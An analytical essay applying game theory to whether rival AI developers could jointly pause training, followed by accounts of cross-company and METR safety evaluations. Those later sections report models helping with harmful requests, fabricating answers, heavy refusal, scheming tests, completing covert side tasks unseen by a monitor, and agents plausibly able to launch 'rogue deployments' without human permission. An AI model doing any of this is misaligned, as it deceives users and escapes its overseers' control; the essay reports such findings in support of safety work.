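Suppose instead that the auditor publishes a report if and only if both companies passed. Each company independently sees it with probability 0.95, and there are no confirmations. If A sees the report, it knows that both passed and believes with probability 0.95 that B has seen it too. If B holds back whenever it sees the report, A's expected payoff from holding back is 2(0.95) − 3(0.05) = 1.75. If A does not see the report, the probability it assigns to both having passed is about 0.31, well below the threshold, so it goes ahead. The same is true of B, so it is an equilibrium for each company to hold back if and only if it sees the report.

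The event that both companies saw the report is 0.95-evident, so when it occurs, it is common 0.95-belief that both passed. When both pass, both hold back about 90 per cent of the time, and one holds back alone about 10 per cent of the time. This channel loses information five times as often as the e-mail network did, but it works because a company that sees the report gets no evidence that the other missed it. In the e-mail game, not receiving a further message is always evidence that the last one did not arrive.

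Turning off the confirmations would have the same effect. If A's computer sends a single e-mail and B's never replies, A assigns a probability of 0.99 to its arrival, and can hold back with an expected payoff of 1.95. Morris and Shin remark that the generals would be very foolish to choose the system with endless confirmations, but add that people often can't choose how information reaches them. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. So a series of meetings between some of the developers may be a poor substitute for one meeting of all of them.

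The larger the loss from waiting alone, the more reliable the report must be. If that loss were L instead of 3, the threshold would be L/(L + 2). A report that each company sees with probability 0.95 would be good enough until L reached 38. If the loss were infinite, only common knowledge would be enough, and A and B would be in the generals' position. Gonczarowski and Moses study games in which the relevant knowledge can arise at different times, and they also find that common knowledge is the right condition for infinite losses and common p-belief for finite ones.

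An undated message with an uncertain delay cannot create common knowledge, and it may not support a joint pause either. Suppose A's message reaches B either immediately or a day later, with equal probability, and the companies have no other way to synchronise. Each day, a company gets 2 if both hold back and −3 if it holds back alone. Suppose also that A expects B to stop training a certain number of days after receiving the message. That many days after sending it, A thinks there is only a one-half chance that B has stopped. Holding back for the next day would give A −0.5 on average, so A waits a day longer. B does not know which day A sent the message, so it will not stop until at least as many days after receipt as A waits after sending. No pair of waiting times satisfies both conditions, so Morris and Shin, who give this argument for two generals, conclude that neither side ever acts.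 A certificate that takes effect on a named day would again avoid the problem.

Common p-belief can also be insufficient when the companies must choose how much to slow down, rather than whether to. In an example from the same paper, two people want to meet somewhere along a street, and both would do better at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. One sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each person's best choice is the probability-weighted average of the places where the other might be. Each person's dry-weather and wet-weather choices are therefore 1 − 2ε times as far apart as the other's. This is possible only if both distances are zero, so the two ignore the weather.

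An agreement to slow down in proportion to a test score might fail in the same way, even if an agreement to either stop or continue would work. The example is extreme because each person's only reason to choose a spot is to be near the other. A developer with its own reasons to slow down more after a worse result would still respond somewhat to the score.

### Small private doubts about the payoffs

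The public report settles whether both companies passed, but the calculation also assumed that both know exactly how much holding back is worth. In practice, A and B would each have their own estimate. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, survey games in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. In their first example, from Carlsson and van Damme, each of two players chooses between a safe action, which always gives 0, and a risky one, which gives θ if both players take it and θ − 1 if only one does. Dividing A's and B's payoffs by 5, which changes none of their choices, gives 0.4 for holding back together and −0.6 for holding back alone, so θ is 0.4 in the running example.

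If θ were common knowledge, any value between 0 and 1 would allow both equilibria. Whatever the other company does, going ahead is best if θ is below 0, and holding back is best if θ is above 1. Now suppose each company sees θ plus a small random error of its own and has no other information about θ.

A company whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks there is a one-half chance that the other has a lower estimate and will go ahead. Its expected payoff from holding back is therefore at most −1/2, so it goes ahead, and so does a company whose estimate is slightly above 0. This raises the level below which everyone goes ahead, and the same reasoning applies to companies just above the new level. The process stops only at 1/2, where a company that thinks the other equally likely to hold back or go ahead expects 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 from holding back. Starting at 1 and working downwards also leads to 1/2.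 The only strategy left is to hold back if one's estimate is above 1/2 and go ahead if it is below.

Since 0.4 is below 1/2, A and B almost certainly go ahead if their errors are small, although both can tell that they would do better to hold back together. Reducing the errors further does not restore the equilibrium in which both hold back. They go ahead because, in the original payoffs, the gain from holding back together, 2, is less than the loss from holding back alone, 3. If the gain were 3 and the loss 2, θ would be 0.6 and the same doubts would leave holding back as the only equilibrium. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Carlsson and van Damme's general result for games with two players and two actions is that players choose the risk-dominant action when the errors are small. The risk-dominant action is roughly the best one for a player who thinks the other is equally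 likely to do either. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2020), in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, say that experiments strongly support this way of predicting which equilibrium people will choose.

The argument extends to many players. If the payoff from holding back depends on the proportion of others who also hold back, each player should act as if every proportion were equally likely. For developers, a joint pause would therefore have to be worth joining on the assumption that, on average, half the others will take part.

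Private estimates do this damage because each company has to guess the other's estimate. When an estimate is public, each company also learns something about what the other believes. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets can react strongly when a central banker repeats what everyone already knew. It may therefore be worth publishing the test results with an assessment of what a joint pause would achieve, even if each company could have assessed this just as accurately in private.

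### What people do in experiments

All these arguments assume that people can reason through many levels of belief about belief. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested this with 680 online participants and 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark. Paired participants played colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They do best to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and to go to their offices otherwise.

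Someone who arrives at 8:50 does not know whether the colleague will be early enough. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but a colleague who arrived at 8:50 would not know this. Each earlier arrival time adds a level of knowledge, but none gives common knowledge, so the only plan that never separates the colleagues is for both always to go to their offices.

Online participants started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. A failure to coordinate could cost each player as much as $9.21, depending on their stated confidence, while a confident success cost only a cent or two. Two people who always went to their offices and said they were very certain would have kept $9.80 each. But the average final bonus was $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. About half of participants chose the canteen at 8:50, and about 90 per cent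 at 8:40. These proportions changed little with practice.

Afterwards, Bolander et al. asked participants what time the two colleagues could have agreed was safe for going to the canteen. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both were in time, although some may have been using "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

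The low earnings do not show that individual choices were foolish. Going to the office alone brings the same kind of penalty as going to the canteen alone, so the canteen is worth choosing if the colleague is slightly more likely than not to be there. This was true for someone arriving at 8:40, since nearly everyone who arrived at 8:30 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The pairs lacked a shared rule, and the answers afterwards suggest that most saw no need for one. A and B, by contrast, have a safe option, going ahead, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would hold back in the e-mail game with a threshold of 3/5. It does suggest that after a few confirmations, staff at both companies might feel they had common knowledge when they did not.

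In other experiments that Bolander and colleagues review, people chose differently after a public announcement than after private messages, even when those messages described what the other participants knew. According to the review, one of these experiments, on market collaboration by Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), found that efforts to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs. This counts against using an exact threshold such as 3/5 to predict behaviour, but not against announcing results publicly.

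### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

So far, a company that goes ahead has received 0 even when the other holds back. Suppose instead that it gets 5 in that case, because training alone gives it a valuable lead. If B holds back, A gets 5 by going ahead and 2 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by going ahead and −3 by holding back. Going ahead is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go ahead and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge that both passed does not change the outcome.

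The two games are part of a continuous range. Let t be what a company gets by going ahead while the other holds back, and suppose both know that both passed. A should then hold back only if 2q − 3(1 − q) is at least tq. If t is at most 2, q must therefore be at least 3/(5 − t).

| Payoff from going ahead alone (t) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| −3 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 |
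| 5 | No level is enough |

The top row corresponds to a variant by Morris and Shin in which a general who stays behind while the other attacks loses as much as one who attacks alone. The threshold is then below one half, and the e-mail game's argument no longer rules out cooperation. As t rises towards 2, the companies need better and better evidence about each other, and above 2 no evidence about each other's tests will help.

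People who disagree about whether developers could pause together often disagree about t. It may be low because a training run that might produce an uncontrollable model is dangerous to the company doing it, whether or not its rivals are training too. Dario Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, and his rivals' support for it, would make sense if they believed this. But if A loses by falling behind, B presumably gains by getting ahead. B would keep most of the profit from its lead, while other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. A company that doubted the danger would have even less reason to give up the lead.

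Public support for a joint pause is weak evidence on this question. When t is 5, B wants A to hold back whether or not B plans to do the same, so B has a reason to sound cooperative. When t is 0, a company that plans to go ahead gains nothing by persuading its rival to wait, so there is less reason to doubt what it says. But A can't tell which case it is in unless it already knows t. Holding back would be better evidence if it required a real sacrifice and rivals could verify it. Even then, a company that stops while others continue may think its own run is too dangerous under any circumstances, which wouldn't show what it would do with a run it considered moderately risky.

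Developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose A has the original payoffs but thinks that, with probability r, B's t is 5, so B would always go ahead. With the public report, A's probability that B will hold back is 0.95(1 − r), which is at least 3/5 if r is at most about 0.37. A could therefore tolerate considerable doubt about B's motives. But a safety evaluation of B's model would not reduce that doubt, because it does not measure what B would gain from a lead.

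If t is 5, certificates can't help unless the payoffs change first. A penalty of 4 for going ahead while the other company holds back would reduce t to 1. Each company would then need to be at least 75 per cent confident in the other, and the public report would again be enough.

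## What silence about a test result reveals

In the public-report example, an auditor published whenever both companies passed, so a company that saw no report had reason to suspect a failure. But developers usually hold their own results and choose whether to publish them. If B says nothing about an evaluation, A has to work out what the silence means. Economists call this a disclosure game, in which one side has information that it can prove but does not have to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions nobody can hide a bad result by staying silent, because others will infer it.

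### The unravelling argument

Suppose B's evaluation gives its model a safety score between 0 and 1, and every score is equally likely beforehand. A knows that B has a score. B can prove its score to A or say nothing, but it can't fake a score. B wants A's estimate to be as high as possible, perhaps because A will hold back only if it thinks B's model is safe.

If A treats silence as uninformative, it estimates a silent B's score at 0.5. B will then publish any score above 0.5, so the scores that stay hidden average 0.25. Once A realises this, B will publish anything above 0.25, which lowers the average hidden score to 0.125, and so on. This process is called unravelling, and it stops only at 0. This is because if B hid every score below some cut-off t, A would estimate a silent B's score at t/2, and B would rather publish any score between t/2 and t. So B publishes everything, and A would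 take silence to mean the worst possible score.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Similarly, if B could prove its exact score but says only that it passed, A should assume that B barely passed. This doesn't follow if the evaluator told B only "pass" or "fail", since B then has nothing more precise to show. Under Grossman's assumptions, sellers disclose everything voluntarily, so a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

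Milgrom's salesman can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman then does best to reveal everything. Suppose an evaluation has ten parts and B publishes eight. A will assume that the other two went badly if it knows there were ten, but will suspect nothing if it thinks there were only eight.

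### When rivals are unsure whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to withhold, as Smith explains in detail in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. A manager with nothing to report can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

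Let q now be A's probability that B has a score. There are two ways for B to be silent. With probability 1 − q it has no score, and A's best estimate for its model is 0.5. With probability qt it has a score below the cut-off t, and these scores average t/2. A's estimate after silence is therefore

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

At the cut-off, B is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate equals t. Rearranging gives

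(q/2)t² + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability that B has a score (q) | B hides scores below (t) | Chance that B is silent | Chance that a silent B is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When q is 0.1, A's estimate after silence falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. So rivals can learn much from silence only if they know, or at least strongly suspect, that a test took place. Even when A is 99 per cent sure that B ran the test, B can hide the worst 9 per cent of scores. A also underestimates the model of a developer that hasn't run the test. At q = 0.8, it estimates the model's score at 0.31, although untested models average 0.5.

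The doubt can also change what A does. Suppose A has publicly passed, B's model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe enough to pass, and B would announce a pass but never a failure. If A is 80 per cent sure that B ran the evaluation, the probability of silence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The probability that B ran no test but has a model that would have passed is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If B is silent, A therefore puts the probability that B's model is safe at 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. This is just above the 3/5 that A needed in the assurance game, so A could still hold back if it expected an untested B to do so. If B had actually failed, it could then keep training while A waited. If A were 95 per cent sure that B had run the evaluation, the probability that B's model is safe would drop to about 0.31, and A would go ahead.

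B's decision depends on what it thinks A knows. Suppose A has privately learned that B ran the test, but B still believes that A puts q at 0.8. B will hide any score below 0.31. A knows that there is a score and can guess B's reasoning, so if B stays silent, A will estimate the score at about 0.15. This estimate isn't misleading, but A still doesn't learn the actual score. Full unravelling requires the existence of the result to be common knowledge, or close to it.

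A also has to know that B could publish the result. Smith points out that the same model covers managers who have information but cannot credibly convey it. If security rules might stop B from publishing a biology result, A can't be sure that B's silence is a choice, even if A knows the test took place.

### When publishing is costly

In a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, which Smith also explains, everyone knows that the firm has a result, but publishing it costs the firm an amount c, such as the fee for verifying the result or the harm from revealing something useful to competitors. B now publishes only if its score minus c is higher than A's estimate after silence. With scores uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the cut-off t satisfies t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, B hides scores below 0.2, and A estimates a silent B's score at 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, B never publishes, and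 A learns nothing from its silence.

Smith adds that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Others' estimate of the firm is the same on average under any disclosure policy, so the cost of publishing is a pure loss. If c is 0.1, B would publish 80 per cent of the time and lose 0.08 on average. This reasoning is weaker for developers who could gain from a joint pause, since they need the information to agree to one.

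Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost of publishing doesn't depend on the result. For an AI developer, it might. Suppose B's model passes a test for the ability to automate AI research because it is bad at AI research. If B published the result, investors and rivals would learn that B is behind. The developers with the safest models might then have the most to lose from publishing, and A could no longer treat silence as a sign of failure. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news may provoke someone else to do something that harms the firm. In some of its equilibria, the firm publishes only moderate results.

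### Running several tests and publishing the best

So far B has had at most one result, but developers can choose which tests to run and how often. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender starts with no information and privately chooses which experiments to run, then decides what to reveal. She can therefore depart from what readers expect both in the experiments she runs and in what she reveals.

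Repetition alone can be very misleading. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any single run of a test, and the runs are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of twenty runs. B could publish a passing run and fully prove that it was genuine. A reader who thought it was the only run would be far too confident in the model.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test, whose result everyone sees, and can then secretly run more tests and reveal only the results it likes. Secret tests do no damage if the receiver knows the maximum number that the sender could run. For example, if A knows that B has time for at most three more tests, B can prove it has hidden nothing by running three that are bound to be uninformative and publishing all three results.

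If A doesn't know the maximum, the harm depends on what B could gain from further tests. In an example like the paper's, A races if it puts the probability that B's model is safe below 1/3, slows down if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and stops if it is above 2/3. B always wants A to do less. If the public test leaves the probability at 1/2, A is inclined to slow down. But B has a reason to run a conclusive test in secret and publish the result only if the model turns out to be safe, since A would then stop. A knows this, so when no second result appears, it thinks the model is less likely to be safe and may race instead of slowing down. If the public test leaves the probability at 3/4, A stops anyway, so B has no use for a secret test.

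Dai and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, whether secret tests can hurt the sender depends on the public test it would choose if it could promise to run no others. If the sender could not gain by revealing more, whatever the result of that test, there is always an equilibrium in which it does as well as if it could make that promise. Otherwise, for some kinds of uncertainty about the number of secret tests, the sender does worse in every equilibrium. So B may benefit from rules that stop it from testing in secret. The problem is smaller if A only decides whether to pause, because B has nothing more to gain once the public test has convinced A. But if the test leaves A almost convinced, B has a strong reason to keep testing.

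Published evaluations often make it hard to see what is missing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 on how fully they described different aspects of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for matters such as how they were chosen and paid. The scores measure the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Still, a reader who doesn't know how much time or access the evaluators had will struggle to guess what they could have found and left out.

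### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average, and were closely related to how much they withheld.

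A small change to the model with uniform scores illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose everyone knows that B has a score, but a fraction n of B's audience is naive, meaning that they ignore B's silence and estimate the score at 0.5. The rest reason correctly, and B wants the average estimate to be as high as possible. B then hides scores below n/(1 + n). If a quarter of the audience is naive, B hides scores below 1/5, and if half is, B hides scores below 1/3.

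Staff at rival developers follow each other's announcements closely and get plenty of feedback, so they may be more suspicious than the participants were. But B's announcements also go to customers, journalists and governments, and B may stay silent to influence them even if A infers that the score is low. In the case where half the audience is naive, A would estimate a silent B's score at 1/6 but couldn't distinguish a score of 0.05 from one of 0.3.

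### Making silence informative

If B announces a test before running it, rivals know to expect a result. The announcement should name the model, the evaluation and the date the results are due. Registering tests this way also makes it harder for B to run several and mention only the best. However, B could rehearse the test privately and register it only if the rehearsal goes well. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until B has registered. Alternatively, developers could agree to test at fixed points, such as before each large training run, so that B doesn't choose when to register.

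Someone also has to make sure that the results are reported. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 per cent met the one-year deadline. Dai and colleagues also describe how the drug company Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Merck had gathered the data in trials after the drug's approval, which companies do not have to register in advance.

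Fixing the threshold in advance stops B from moving it to fit its score, but doesn't make B publish a failure. If publishing the threshold would reveal too much about the test, B can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to it and later show that the threshold hasn't changed.

When several companies take part in a joint evaluation, the organiser can remove doubt about whether a result exists by publishing who joined and who withdrew. METR's pilot with four developers let them withdraw silently, and if one had done so, rivals might have thought it had never taken part. But some companies may join only because they can leave quietly, so publishing withdrawals could reduce participation. The organiser could partly offset this by also publishing whom it invited, so that refusals to join would be visible too.

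Reporting every run prevents B from publishing only a lucky one, provided that someone else can count the runs. An auditor could count them from B's logs, or an evaluator could keep the questions and administer every run itself. The result about uninformative tests suggests that a reliable upper limit on the number of runs may be enough, since B can then account for all of them.

These measures do little to reduce what B loses by publishing. To reduce that loss, B has to be able to reveal less, for example by publishing only whether it passed and showing the evidence to an auditor. For readers who aren't suspicious enough of silence, a public register could list each overdue result beside the developer's name, so that they wouldn't have to infer anything. The standard form that Staufer and colleagues propose for evaluation reports would similarly expose missing details, because an empty field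 is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. Under their scoring, a report that said nobody had reviewed the evaluation, and justified this, could get full marks for that item.

### Showing results only to those who show theirs

A party with good news may refuse to prove it because the proof would expose something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The second country doesn't know whether the first is militarily strong or weak. The first could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the second could then attack by surprise. So the first country may refuse inspection even if it is strong. If the second thinks strength is unlikely enough, it makes an offer too low for a strong country to accept, and they go to war. An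 AI developer may face a similar problem if the evidence that its model is safe would also show rivals how it trained the model.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party submits a "device", a binding commitment that depends on the other parties' commitments. The device determines what the party will do and to whom it will reveal its private information. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all reveal their information to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one party submits something else, the others share information only among themselves and punish that party. In the war example, the inspected country would reveal its weak point only to a country that had bound itself not to attack it.

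Their main result is a "folk theorem", which in game theory means a result that describes every payoff equilibria can produce. With these devices, an outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if some joint plan can achieve it and each party expects to do at least as well as it would under punishment. During punishment, the punished party knows only its own information, while the others know each other's and choose the plan that leaves it worst off. Efficient outcomes, which nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, are therefore possible in equilibrium whenever they meet this condition. Nobody can gain by pretending to have different information, because the devices require proof.

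Conditional commitments can do more than a certificate. In the prisoner's dilemma where going ahead alone has a payoff of 5, companies A and B both go ahead even if it is common knowledge that both passed. With conditional devices, each could commit to reveal its result if the other has made the same commitment, and then to hold back if both passed. In all other cases it would go ahead. A company that refused to commit would get at most 0, because its rival would go ahead, whereas two companies that committed and passed would get 2 each.

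The result needs strong assumptions:

- Each party can prove its private information and cannot fake it.
- Commitments are binding, and each can depend on what the others are.
- The parties start with the same probabilities for each other's private information.
- They have a trusted source of random numbers, for plans that involve chance.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires. They present it as an ideal standard for cooperation without a trusted third party.

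Conditional disclosure can also be circular. If A reveals its result only if B does, and B only if A does, neither may ever reveal anything. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking whether the other side has submitted exactly the agreed device, but this means they would reject one that behaved identically but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe computer programs that simulate each other and cooperate with any program that cooperates with them. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates without checking further, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

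Two developers that trust the same auditor could do part of this without such programs. Each would give its result to the auditor, which would release both or neither, so neither company would have to disclose first. This would not bind them to hold back afterwards, or stop either from using what it learned about the other's model. The auditor would also have to choose the release rule carefully, because if it announced only joint passes, a company that had passed would learn from the auditor's silence that its rival had failed.

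## Developers testing each other, and one evaluator testing several

B controls its own results, so A has to guess what B's silence means. A would have to guess less if it could test B's model itself, or if a single evaluator tested both companies' models. Developers, METR and several governments tried such arrangements between 2024 and 2026. These give some idea of how much one developer can learn about another, and how much each then knows about what the other has learned, though nobody set them up to support a joint pause.

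### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's models, and on 27 August they published their findings in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, and a product such as ChatGPT, which has extra filters and instructions, may behave differently.

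Anthropic found no "egregiously misaligned" model from either company. Overall, it judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. However, in one test of thousands of simulated conversations held by an AI agent, o4-mini did worse than Anthropic's best public models on many measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user pushed against them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's trained-in safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

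Both companies were looking for kinds of harmful behaviour that a model might attempt. They did not measure results against a threshold, so no model passed or failed, and some of the scores could not have supported a threshold. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues treat the absolute values as meaningless, though they think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

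Both companies also had trouble testing models they had not built. Anthropic's main set-up, designed for Claude, required models to use software tools in an unfamiliar way, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. Another Anthropic test measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own set-up, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. If A tests B's model badly, it may conclude that the model is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

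OpenAI's tests had a different bias. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to other models, including Claude. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well, and Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts did not reach. Automated scoring also caused problems. In one set of jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and decided that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.

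The exercise did better at making each company's findings known to the other. The companies exchanged results before publication, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, and then released them on the same day, so what each had found about the other's models was close to common knowledge between them. When an outside auditor vouches for B, B may still wonder whether A believes the auditor. Here, OpenAI could read Anthropic's own verdict that it was not "acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control from any of the models in the exercise. However, if A would gain from B holding back, A has a reason to exaggerate the danger from B's model, and B's customers and regulators might believe A.

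The larger limitation is that the exercise covered only public models, while a developer deciding whether to postpone a training run needs to know about unreleased ones. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic had finished testing and before either company published, so Anthropic's findings were about OpenAI's older models by the time they came out. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that rely on a model's private reasoning text. Competition probably explains both limits. Anthropic could already use o3 as a customer, so OpenAI revealed little by letting Anthropic test it. Early access to GPT-5 would have shown a rival what OpenAI was about to release, and the reasoning text might have helped that rival train a competing model.

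The companies also differed on how much to repeat the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard tools would make later rounds easier. It saw a role for government institutes in this area. Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials could be more scalable. A could then test B's public models without B's agreement, but it still couldn't test B's internal models, and B could train its next model to do well on the published tests.

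### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached the internal models that the two companies had kept from each other. It assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the resulting Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. METR describes a process with four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text that a model produces as it reasons towards an answer. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing.
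2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report.

METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the process to be repeated at intervals rather than at each product launch. The assessment therefore covered models that staff used only internally, whether or not the company planned to sell them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits this breadth and depth of access with letting it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

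METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

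The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for review and approval. METR notified the companies by sending them a draft one week before the planned publication date, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had less independence when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June.

The companies could redact or anonymise their own information, so METR's report included a statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without this statement, a reader who knows that B has removed something might assume the worst, like the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model. METR could vouch for the limited importance of the removed material because it had seen it.

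Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the report. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Even a perfectly judged statement of this kind would not tell A everything it wanted to know. A company might care a great deal about which of its rivals had an incident, even if the name made no difference to a conclusion about the industry.

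METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A would have learned more about B from a ranking, but the company at the bottom would have had a strong reason to leave. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its non-public information, so it could read its private report before deciding. The companies with the worst reports had the most reason to withdraw. If any did, the published finding would make the whole group that METR had examined look safer than it was.

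How much A can infer about B from a finding about a whole group depends on the finding. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test, and an evaluator they all trust announces that all four passed. Every company then knows every other company's result, and the passes are common knowledge, although the evaluator has revealed no details about any company. Suppose instead that the evaluator announces only that at least one of the four failed. If A knows that it passed, its estimate of the probability that B failed rises from 10 per cent to about 37 per cent. If A knows that it failed, it learns nothing new about B from the announcement. B doesn't know whether A passed, so B cannot tell how much A now suspects it of failing.

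METR's public finding about the industry was partly like the announcement that all four passed, because the limit on what agents could do appears to apply to every participant. If so, A learned that B's agents could not have sustained a large rogue deployment in early 2026, and B knew that A could read this. But A did not learn whether B's agents were closer to the limit than its own, or whose monitoring was better. An auditor who works with several developers could also give each of them a separate verdict on the others, but the pilot did not include this, and no developer received another's detailed result.

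Even the shared finding became dated quickly. METR published it nine weeks after the assessment period ended and expected the risk to rise within months. A developer deciding in late May whether to start a training run would have needed to know what its rivals had built since March. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the 11-week investigation it published on 5 November covered only Anthropic, as The Indian Express notes.

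### Governments run the same tests

If different evaluators test A and B, each company also has to know whether the evaluators would have reached the same result on the same model. The US and UK government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they ran "separate but complementary" tests and shared their findings with OpenAI before the release. Two teams can cover more ground than one by running different tests, but this doesn't show how far their results would agree on the same test.

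An international network of government institutes has worked on this problem through joint testing exercises. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The same three countries led the next exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other network members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Both exercises were mainly intended to develop better shared methods, not to decide whether any developer had passed.

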